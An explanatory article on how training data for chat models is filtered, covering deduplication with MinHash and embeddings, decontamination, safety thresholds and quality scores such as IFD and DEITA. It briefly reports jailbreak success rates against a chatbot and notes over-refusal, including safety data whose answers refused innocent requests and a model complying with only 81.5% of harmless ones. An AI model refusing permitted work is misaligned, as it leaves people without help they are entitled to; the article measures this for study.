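# Filtering instruction data, conversation logs and jailbreak examples for training language models

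## What data is a chat model trained on, and what does it mean to filter it?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to answer people's requests. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far, and its predictions depend on the text it was trained on. Filtering means deciding, before training, whether to keep, remove or change each example in that text. There are millions of examples, so software does nearly all of the filtering.

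### The three stages of training

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) write in *WildChat* that chatbots are usually trained in three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and, optionally, training on people's preferences between answers.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model to better predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published its data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model. It continues text fluently, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is generally not yet suited to any practical use. For example, it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

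Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model further on requests paired with the answers it should reproduce. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models was trained on about 2.27 million such examples, most of them mathematics, science and code. Roughly 90,000, or 4%, came from three collections of safety data. The share can be much lower. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, had about 16,000 refusal-style examples among 3.7 million conversations, or less than 0.5%.

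Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with a label marking the better one, and shifts the model towards that answer. People can supply the labels, but developers now often get them from models. For Apertus 1.5, the model wrote 12 replies to each request, a second model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became a pair. For the 200,000 pairs used to train their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues had a strong model write the preferred answer and a much weaker model write the rejected one, which removed the need to compare the two. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass a check.

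### Instructions, logs and negative examples

An instruction dataset pairs requests with the answers a model should learn to give. For example, the request might be "Why does bread rise?" and the answer might be that yeast turns sugar into carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. People or models write these entries specifically for the dataset, and the entries tend to be short and tidy.

A conversation log records what real users wrote to a chatbot and what it replied. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, pastes in a CV complete with phone number, complains that the draft sounds stiff and gets a second one. Nobody wrote that for training. It has a private phone number in it, and a first answer that the user disliked. Zhao and colleagues compared their own log, WildChat, with several other collections, and the differences in shape are large:

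| Collection | Origin of the requests | Conversations | Average exchanges per conversation | Average length of a user's message, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Written by a model | 52,002 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Dolly | Written by experts | 15,011 | 1.00 | 110 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real users | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 70 |
| WildChat | Real users | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 296 |

A negative example is a harmful request or answer that developers keep in the training data so that the model learns what not to do. For example, the data might include a request for how to secretly read a partner's messages, paired with an answer in which the model declines and offers to talk about the worry behind the request. Some negative examples start from a jailbreak, a request worded to make a model give an answer it was trained not to give.

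These kinds of data overlap. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, made an instruction dataset from WildChat, a conversation log. They took about 83,000 requests and replaced the chatbot's replies with new answers from another model, DeepSeek R1.

### A score and a threshold

Nearly every filter has a scoring rule, which gives each example *x* a number *s(x)*, and a threshold *t*. The filter flags the example if *s(x)* is above *t*. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training*, describe the outcome as a binary score, 1 for an example that is kept and 0 for one that is removed.

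The scores can measure different things. *GR-SAP* (2026), a method for preserving a model's safety training during later fine-tuning, applies several in sequence to the requests it generates. One measures how predictable the wording is to a small language model, and the method removes requests at either extreme. A second measures the similarity between two requests, and if it exceeds 0.85, the method keeps only one of them. A third measures relevance to the intended topic, with a cut-off of 0.5.

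Whoever sets a filter's threshold has to balance letting harmful text through against removing legitimate text. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter on incoming requests, which involves the same trade-off as filtering training data. A stricter threshold let the model answer fewer harmful requests but blocked more legitimate ones. How much the threshold mattered depended on the test. Almost none of the requests in AdvBench, which the filter scored as very harmful, got through at a wide range of thresholds. The harmful part of XSTest was harder, and the model answered many more of those requests as the threshold was loosened. A developer who tuned the filter on AdvBench alone would therefore underestimate the threshold's effect.

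Removing some harmless examples by mistake is sometimes acceptable. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, searched their fine-tuning data for text that overlapped with test questions, since a model that has seen the questions gets inflated scores. In their instruction-following data, most of the matches shared only a format with a known test. They kept the threshold at 0.5 anyway, because losing some harmless examples did little damage.

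Reflection, the company that trained the Beam model, puts a number on this bargain in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The efficiency of a filter is the rise in average quality among the text that remains, divided by the fraction of text removed:

*e = (average quality after − average quality before) / fraction removed*

If dropping 20% of the text raises the average mark from 2.0 to 2.3, the efficiency is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Dropping text at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

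That formula measures quality, which is separate from safety. A clear, accurate, well-organised guide to forging prescriptions would score highly for quality but should never be used as a model answer. A clumsy, misspelled reply about boiling an egg is harmless, though it may deserve deletion for its poor quality. If a developer combined both properties into a single score, good writing could offset dangerous content. The pipeline in *JT-Safe* (2025) therefore uses separate models for safety and text quality. Reflection also tested its quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately tricky documents, including well-written ones on taboo subjects.

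Quality filtering and safety filtering overlap slightly. Writer designed the checks for its Palmyra x6 model with quality in mind, but according to the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), they also removed looping and off-task behaviour before the model could learn it. Removing such malfunctions is still very different from recognising a competent answer to a dangerous question.

### What happens to a flagged example

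Deletion is only one way to filter data. In a hypothetical log, a user asks for a fake doctor's note to get out of work, and the chatbot writes a convincing one.

The developers can delete the whole exchange. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using fixed rules to do this for harmful content and personal data, and reports 871,000 examples remaining after all its filters. Deletion takes little effort, but it also removes the request, which could have been used to teach the model to refuse.

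Developers can rewrite an example, keeping the request and replacing the reply with a better one. Xu and colleagues did this with a publicly available safety dataset after finding that some of its answers were harmful and others refused innocent requests. One model wrote new answers and another checked them. Rewriting also works on ordinary prose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web text into text that explains the risks, in a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens.

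Relabelling changes how a text is rated without changing its words. If an annotator marked the fake note as the better of two answers, perhaps because it did what the user wanted, the developers can swap the labels.

Tagging a document means adding a marker to its text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) inserted a special marker at random points in harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token. The model learns to associate the marker with harmful content, and developers can later use that association to steer it away from such content.

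Finally, the developers can keep the fake note as a negative example. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a model answers each harmful request three times. If it refuses at least once and complies at least once, the refusal becomes the preferred answer and the unsafe one the rejected answer. Ettinger and colleagues left all their rejected answers unfiltered, reasoning that a bad answer can make a useful contrast. Whether a harmful answer is a fault in the data therefore depends on its label, so a filter can't identify these faults from the text alone.

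### A typical pipeline, in order

The first step is to collect conversations. Zhao and colleagues collected over a million by giving users free access to a chatbot in exchange for consent to record and publish what they typed. The next step is to remove personal data. The team used software to search for names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and scrambled users' network addresses before release.

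Deduplication removes repeats and can shrink a collection more than any other step. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages for Beam, and dropping exact copies left 97 billion. After setting aside the non-English part, the company had 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut that to 53 trillion, simple rules about the text cut it to 19.5 trillion, and trained quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the 111 trillion.

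Quality scoring can go wrong on a similar scale. Reflection tested a widely used set of rules for web text on the technical documents it had kept. The rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens, about 1.8 trillion in all. The company had avoided this by first sorting mathematics, code and science into separate streams and writing different rules for each.

Safety screening usually comes late in data preparation. Liang and colleagues describe the process as a funnel in which the amount of data shrinks while the models that process it grow more capable. Hashing a page takes almost no compute, but having a large model read a conversation and judge its intent takes much more, so it makes sense to remove duplicates and junk first.

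The last step is mixing, which sets how much of each source goes into training. Ettinger and colleagues trained small test runs on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other category, to see what each category added. Safety data raised the average on general benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9, although both coding scores fell. Proportions can also undo careful filtering. When Xu and colleagues repeated a small set of instruction data five times near the end of pretraining, benchmark scores rose but safety got worse. They attributed the decline in safety to the model overfitting on a handful of refusals.

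The order is not fixed. The Olmo 3 team, for one, checked for overlap with test questions only after mixing.

### Precision and recall

Every filter misses some unsafe examples and wrongly flags some safe ones. Suppose a developer filters 1,000,000 conversations, of which 5% are unsafe. The filter finds 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged and removed | Left in | Total |
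|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Safe | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the filter flags, here 40,000 of 50,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, here 40,000 of 59,000, or about 68%, so almost a third of the deleted conversations were harmless. Of the 941,000 conversations left for training, 10,000 are unsafe. That is about 1.1%, roughly a fifth of the share before filtering.

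Neither precision nor recall means much alone. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a filter can reach high precision by flagging only a few items. Flagging everything gives perfect recall. Precision also depends on how common unsafe material is. If only 0.5% of the conversations were unsafe, the same filter would catch 4,000 unsafe conversations and wrongly flag 19,900 safe ones, so its precision would drop to about 17%.

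Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, since a filter that flagged nothing in the original pool would be right 95% of the time. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting models reason before giving a verdict tended to raise their accuracy. But with wrongful flags held to 1% of safe items, one safety classifier found 40.0% of the unsafe items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. In the invented pool, it would catch 20,000 unsafe conversations without reasoning and 6,900 with it.

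These measurements assume that somebody knows which conversations are truly unsafe. In practice, people label a sample. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how volunteers labelled a representative subset for the first Apertus models, and the team used their labels to evaluate and calibrate the classifier that would handle the rest. Recall is harder to estimate this way than precision. A random sample of 1,000 from the invented pool would contain about 50 unsafe conversations, and the filter would miss around ten of them, too few for a reliable estimate. Reflection had the same problem with a filter for garbled page scans. It sampled the risky pages more heavily and then weighted the results back to the true proportions, which gave a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%.

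### From the filter to the model

Precision and recall measure how well the filter works, not whether the trained model is safer. Model safety is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or jailbreaks that obtain a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues studied seven jailbreaks that users had copied from the internet into their chatbot, and found success rates from about 16% to 71%. They counted an attack as successful if either of two automatic classifiers flagged the reply, so the classifiers' mistakes affect these rates. For example, a harmful reply in polite language could be counted as a failed attack.

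Attack success rate should be reported alongside how often a model complies with harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score zero. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests on the company's own tests, which implies an attack success rate of about 11%. It also reports that Beam complies with 81.5% of harmless requests.

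## How are duplicates found, and what does clustering add?

Conversation logs contain many repeats because people paste in prompts they found online, send the same message twice, or run scripts that submit one template hundreds of times. A request that appears 500 times in the training data has roughly 500 times the influence of one that appears once. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies and paraphrases take more work.

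### Exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function two different texts almost never share one. To find exact copies, software computes each example's code and checks whether an earlier example had the same one, without comparing the texts directly.

The developer still has to decide which parts of an example to hash. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that prepares fine-tuning data and hashes each request together with its answer, so the same request with two different answers counts as two examples. For preference data, the hash also covers the preferred and rejected answers.

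Exact hashing misses a copy if even one character has changed. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching caught 5.81% of 13,197 real user prompts from WildChat as duplicates, while MinHash, which tolerates small edits, caught 31.32%.

### MinHash, step by step

MinHash estimates how much the wording of two texts overlaps. It first cuts each text into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words or characters. With three-word shingles, "write a short poem about my cat" becomes "write a short", "a short poem", "short poem about", "poem about my" and "about my cat". If "dog" replaces "cat", only the last shingle changes.

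The overlap between two sets of shingles, *A* and *B*, is their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both together:

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

The cat and dog requests share four shingles out of six, so their similarity is 0.67.

Next, a hash function gives every shingle a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number is exactly their Jaccard similarity. The cat and dog requests, for example, contain six different shingles between them. The hash numbers are effectively random, so each shingle is equally likely to have the lowest one. The two texts' minima match only if the shingle with the lowest number appears in both texts, because otherwise the text without it has a higher minimum. The texts share four of the six shingles, so their minima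 match with probability 4/6.

A single hash function only shows whether two documents match or not, so developers use many. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes using 112 hash functions on five-character shingles, which reduces a document of any length to a signature of 112 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the documents. For a true similarity of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.04.

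Short signatures don't solve the whole problem, because a million texts form about 500 billion pairs. Banding avoids comparing most of them. The software divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two texts only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For texts with similarity *s*, the chance that a given band matches is *s^r*. The chance that it doesn't is *1 − s^r*, and the chance that all *b* bands fail is *(1 − s^r)^b*. The chance of at least one match is therefore

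*1 − (1 − s^r)^b*

The table works this out for 20 bands of five numbers, and for the 14 bands of eight in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*.

| Similarity *s* | Chance of a match, *r* = 5, *b* = 20 | Chance of a match, *r* = 8, *b* = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

The first setting finds nearly every pair at 0.8, but it also returns almost half the pairs at 0.5, which the software then has to check and reject. The second leaves much less to check but misses about 8% of the pairs at 0.8.

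After banding, Reflection computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair for its fine-tuning tasks and accepted a match only at 0.95 or above, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This check removes false matches, but it can't recover a pair that banding missed. The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* links all the matching pairs into groups and keeps one document from each. If A resembles B and B resembles C, linking puts all three in one group, even if A and C are not very similar.

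Shingles work less well on short instructions. Changing "poem" to "story" in the cat request alters three of its five shingles, and the similarity falls to 2/8, or 0.25. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a model writes new instructions from a small starting set, compared each new instruction with the existing ones using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The poem and story requests share six of their seven words in order, for a score of 0.86. Self-Instruct rejected anything at 0.7 or above, so it would have dropped the second request, which MinHash would almost certainly have kept.

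### Copies in meaning

Semantic deduplication looks for texts that mean nearly the same thing even when they share few words, such as "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and "My rug has a merlot stain, help". It does this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

SemDeDup, published in 2023, is the best-known version. It computes an embedding for every text, then groups the embeddings with k-means clustering. K-means picks *k* points as starting centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. SemDeDup then compares texts only within their own cluster and, where several are closer together than a set limit, keeps one. For a million texts in 1,000 equal clusters, this cuts the number of comparisons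 from about 500 billion to 500 million. However, it misses near-identical texts that fall into different clusters.

Searching for copied wording and searching for similar meaning catch different duplicates. *FOLD* (2026) describes a faster way to find copied wording and presents it as a complement to semantic deduplication. More aggressive semantic deduplication may not improve results further. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports applying D4, a more aggressive successor to SemDeDup, to manufacturing texts already cleaned with SemDeDup. This required more computation and brought no further gain on the test used in the paper.

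### What repeats look like in a real log

WildChat-4.8M is a later, larger release of the WildChat log. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, cleaned it to train a model that imitates human users. They started from the version that excludes the 1.54 million conversations already flagged as toxic.

| Step | Conversations left | Share removed at this step |
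|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,199,860 | |
| Remove identical conversations | 2,869,082 | 10% |
| Remove overlap with WildChat-1M | 2,110,103 | 26% |
| Keep only English | 1,016,665 | 52% |
| Remove heavily repeated phrases | 247,830 | 76% |

The last step dropped a conversation if the user's first message contained a run of seven words or tokens that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. The same rule removed only 36% of the English conversations in the older WildChat-1M. Suh and colleagues attribute the larger drop in the newer log to how common repeated queries are there. Some widely copied prompts are jailbreaks.

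This rule is much harsher than deduplication because it keeps no copy. It may also remove original requests. "I want you to act as a" is seven words long, so if that opening is common enough, the rule removes every request that contains it, whatever comes next. That loss is acceptable for Suh and colleagues, who wanted natural user language, but a developer training an assistant would probably want to keep at least one copy of each popular request.

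### Clusters as a map of the data

Clustering can also show a developer what a collection contains. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took user prompts from 100,000 random English conversations in their log and dropped the very short and very long prompts. They sorted the rest into 20 clusters with k-means, then had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each cluster.

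Five clusters were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe topics. Two others contained many near-identical prompts built on the same template. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted these prompts in batches. A filter that checks one message at a time would have trouble detecting the repetition, since each prompt may look ordinary. Researchers also cluster jailbreaks by the tactic they use.

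Dividing 100,000 conversations into 20 clusters is coarse, though. A small but dangerous topic can be grouped with a large harmless one, and a summary of the prompts nearest the cluster's centre won't include it.

### Grading a sample to judge the whole

Grading every document with a large model is expensive, so *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) grades only a sample from each cluster. It uses hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges neighbouring groups into a tree, with small, specific clusters at the bottom and broad ones at the top.

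Starting with the top-level clusters, a model grades up to 100 random passages from each cluster on a scale from 0 to 5. In one version, the method labels the whole cluster good if the average is 3 or more and bad if it is 1 or less. If the average falls in between, the method repeats the process on the smaller clusters inside it. This concentrates the grading on the mixed parts of the collection, and the model graded less than 10% of the passages.

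Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on the filtered text. Average scores across eight benchmarks were 1% to 5% higher, in relative terms, than with unfiltered text. The method also beat a standard quality classifier at the two smaller model sizes and tied with it at the largest, but the comparison is inconclusive because the method and the classifier used different models as graders.

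They also prove a guarantee. With probability at least *1 − δ*, the average quality of the text kept falls short of the threshold by no more than

*√(log(1.3K/δ) / N)*

where *K* is the number of clusters in the final division and *N* is the sample size. This is loose in practice. With 1,000 clusters, samples of 100 and *δ* = 0.05, it comes to about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark results are better evidence that the method works.

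Judging a cluster by its average works better for quality than for safety. A few dull pages in a good cluster do little damage. But if 1% of the pages in a cluster are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time. Even if one is included, a single bad grade among 100 barely changes the average.

### Removing test questions

Decontamination removes benchmark questions from training data. It uses the same tools as deduplication but compares the training data with the tests. Conversation logs need it because users type test questions into chatbots. Zheng and colleagues warn that their log may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two common benchmarks. The same problem can affect safety tests, because a model trained on a test's harmful requests paired with refusals may score well without having learned to refuse new ones.

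Jaccard similarity is a poor way to detect a short question inside a long document. With 13-token shingles, a 50-token question and a 5,000-token document that contains all of it have a similarity below 0.01. For its pretraining data, Reflection instead measured the fraction of the question's shingles that appeared in the document, and removed the document if that fraction reached 30%. For fine-tuning tasks, the company kept Jaccard similarity but lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 when one of the two texts came from a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that this filtering can still miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents.

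In *Tucano 2 Cool*, a report on a family of Portuguese language models, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) searched their synthetic data for matching runs of 8 to 32 tokens. They also allowed for small differences, such as a changed punctuation mark or one substituted token. This method catches light edits but misses a question reworded from scratch.

### Is more deduplication better?

*TuneAhead* (2026), a paper on predicting fine-tuning results, reports that in datasets with many near-copies, the model's error fell less and its parameters changed less. It attributes this to the model repeatedly receiving almost the same correction. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that on web text, adding a second deduplication method to MinHash gave better results than MinHash alone.

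The most direct test on fine-tuning data found little effect. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 reasoning examples at a time. They varied how strictly they deduplicated the questions and how many answers they collected for each one. These are the average benchmark scores for the science questions:

| Deduplication | 1 answer per question | 4 answers | 16 answers |
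|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Near-copies too | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5, so most of these differences could be noise, and Guha and colleagues saw no clear trend. They used exact deduplication for mathematics and science and none for code. The result may not carry over to chat logs, because their questions came from sources chosen for quality. A model still learns something from a repeated question with a new worked answer, but probably not from a template that a script submitted a thousand times.

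Some developers deliberately limit deduplication. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) removed exact repeats within each source of their pretraining collection but did not look for near-copies across sources. They wanted to keep, for example, differently formatted versions of the same Wikipedia article, because they believed that variety in style helps a model generalise. They also cite the FineWeb-Edu team, who found that removing near-copies across their whole large educational web dataset made models worse and suspected that it had discarded too much good text. Corrêa and colleagues deduplicated across all their ready-made datasets, which they expected to overlap heavily, but treated each new crawl of the web separately.

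### Memorisation and lost examples

The case for deduplication is stronger for memorisation than for benchmark scores. Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Lee and colleagues that models trained on deduplicated text emit memorised passages ten times less often. In conversation logs, memorisation also affects privacy. If a user sent a message containing a phone number 40 times, the number appears 40 times in the training data, and deduplication still leaves one copy.

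Deleting copies usually helps rare examples by raising their share of the remaining data, but it can also remove a rare variant of a common text. For example, two 100-word messages might be identical except that one asks how to *find* a tracker on a car and the other how to *hide* one. With three-word shingles, their similarity is about 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 would delete one of them, while Reflection's 0.95 would keep both. Keeping both matters because a model should help with the first request and refuse the second, and training on the pair teaches it the difference.

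*Merlin* (2026) mentions SoftDedup, which gives duplicates less weight in training instead of deleting them. Developers who do delete duplicates can choose which copy to keep. Reflection ranked its pretraining documents by source and quality and removed the lower-ranked one of each pair. In a chat log, the same request may have one careful answer and one harmful answer. A filter that compares only the requests and keeps whichever came first could easily keep the harmful answer.

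## How is the quality of an instruction example scored?

After deduplication, a dataset still contains wrong answers, vague requests and replies that miss the point. Developers score the remaining examples to drop the worst or keep only the best. There is no agreed definition of quality, so depending on the method, a high score can mean that an answer is accurate, a request is difficult, or the text is merely long.

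### The case for a small, clean set

Much of the interest in quality scoring dates from LIMA, a model from Meta. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online communities, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with other models' answers, and rated LIMA's as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples in Alpaca. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in.

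They also tested quality and quantity separately on a smaller model. Filtering 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from the Stack Exchange websites raised the average helpfulness grade by 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise the grade further.

Choosing examples by hand takes a lot of work, so *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca answers from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Three people compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained on these examples with one trained on all of Alpaca. The model trained on the filtered data won on 63 of 160 requests, lost on 33 and tied on 64. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples.

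Filtering lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 47.9 with the full dataset to 46.1. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset, leaving only 85 coding examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's weaker coding to this.

Later work narrowed LIMA's conclusion. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that 1,000 mathematics examples improved mathematics performance far more than 1,000 LIMA-style examples did. For reasoning, Guha and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples, and their final dataset has 1.2 million. A small set seems enough to teach a conversational style, but not every skill.

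### Rules, judges and reward models

Scoring examples with hand-written rules takes the least compute and human effort. For Stack Exchange answers, Zhou and colleagues set a length range of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and excluded answers written in the first person or referring to other answers. Rules like these filter out fragments and forum chatter, but they don't check accuracy, so a 2,000-character answer claiming that the sun orbits the earth would pass.

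A language model can score an example's content when given the request, the answer and a rubric. Chen and colleagues used a rubric with one criterion, accuracy, and told the model to explain its score after giving it. Other rubrics cover helpfulness or the clarity of the request.

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge two public instruction datasets, Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, each with about a million examples. The model rated more than 80% of the requests in both as good or excellent, and about 10% as poor or very poor. The poor requests lacked context or were unclear. In single exchanges, they tended to have worse answers. Longer conversations that began with a poor request often had good answers anyway, because the user clarified the request later.

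A reward model is trained on preference data to give each answer a single number, *r*. The usual training method assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

*1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))*

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that A is preferred is about 82%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one request would not change the predictions. Reward models are therefore better suited to choosing among answers to the same request than to applying one threshold across a whole dataset. Developers also use them to sort whole datasets. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025), for example, uses reward scores to divide examples into high and low quality.

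### Difficulty

Training a model on requests it can already answer well teaches it little. The simplest way to find harder requests is to have a model rate their difficulty.

Guha and colleagues compared many ways of choosing questions for reasoning data. The best method for code was to keep the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult. For mathematics and science, it was to keep the questions that a model answered at greatest length. The best filter beat random selection by about 4% for mathematics and 6% for code. These model-based filters also beat filters based on embeddings or fastText, a fast text classifier that developers often use on web pages.

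Filtering the answers didn't help. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. In mathematics, training on randomly selected answers gave an average score of 64.8, compared with 61.4 for answers verified by a GPT model. This may be because models make more mistakes on hard questions, so checking for correctness removes more of the questions that are most useful for training.

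### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much a request helps a model predict the answer. It uses the model's loss, the average over the answer's tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave each one. Surprising text has a high loss. The score is the loss with the request divided by the loss without it:

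*IFD = L(answer | request) / L(answer)*

Suppose the request is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer is "It is Canberra", with each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Probability without the request | Loss | Probability with the request | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Canberra | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
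| Average | | 3.53 | | 0.34 |

The IFD is 0.34 / 3.53, or about 0.10. The request makes the answer easy to predict, so the model has little to learn from this example. A request for a haiku about rain allows many possible poems, so it might lower the loss only from 3.0 to 2.4, giving an IFD of 0.8. If an error in the dataset paired a translation request with a paragraph about tyre pressure, the request might raise the loss from 2.5 to 2.6, giving an IFD of 1.04. Li and colleagues discard examples that score above 1 as mismatches and keep the highest-scoring examples below 1.

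Before scoring, the researchers briefly trained the model on 1,000 examples, ten from each of 100 clusters, to give it some practice at following instructions. They then trained a fresh model on the highest-scoring 5% of the Alpaca data. When people compared its answers with the original Alpaca model's on 100 requests, the new model won 49, lost 26 and tied 25. As with AlpaGasus, general knowledge suffered, with the MMLU score falling from 41.7 to 36.5.

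*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) still uses the method, discarding examples with an IFD of 1 or more and keeping the top tenth of the rest. But *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* treats a high IFD as a sign of an ambiguous or unhelpful instruction, which is almost the opposite reading. Both readings can be right, because a demanding request with a good answer and a vague request with a barely relevant answer can both score 0.9.

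### Combining complexity, quality and diversity

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, compared several scores. They used each score to choose 6,000 examples, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on them, and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. They ran the comparison on two pools, one of 300,000 relatively good examples and one of 100,000 poorer, more repetitive examples.

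| Selection method | Better pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| ChatGPT's score for accuracy | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| New complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| New quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

IFD did slightly better than random selection in the better pool and very badly in the poorer one, as one would expect if the top scores there went mostly to bad answers. Choosing the longest answers nearly matched the best result in the poorer pool. ChatGPT's scores did worse than random selection in both pools, although Liu and colleagues could afford to score only 50,000 examples from each this way.

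The last two rows are the basis of the paper's own method, DEITA. For the complexity score, ChatGPT made each of 2,000 requests harder five times, for example by adding constraints, then ranked and scored all six versions together. A small model trained to predict these scores could then rate the whole pool with little compute. DEITA builds its quality score the same way, using successively better answers instead of harder requests.

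DEITA multiplies an example's complexity score by its quality score, which penalises an example that is weak on either one. A complex request with a bad answer might score 6 × 1 = 6, while a moderate request with a decent answer might score 3 × 3 = 9. Adding the scores would rank the first example higher, 7 to 6.

The method then works down the ranking from the top until it reaches the target size. It skips any example whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one already chosen, according to *GemMaroc* (2025). (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.) A model trained on the 6,000 examples that DEITA chose from the better pool scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, against 5.84 for a model trained on a random 6,000. A model trained on the original LIMA dataset scored 4.29, perhaps partly because MT-Bench uses conversations with several turns and LIMA contains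 none.

### Is a score better than chance?

DEITA's advantage over random selection did not carry over reliably to other settings. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested a range of published methods, each choosing 10,000 examples from a large pool. None consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point, and most results fell within the range of five random draws. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) found that methods that worked on one dataset or benchmark often failed on another, and that scoring the data could cost more than training on all of it. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used pools of millions of examples and found that many methods did worse than random selection, although one based on embeddings did better.

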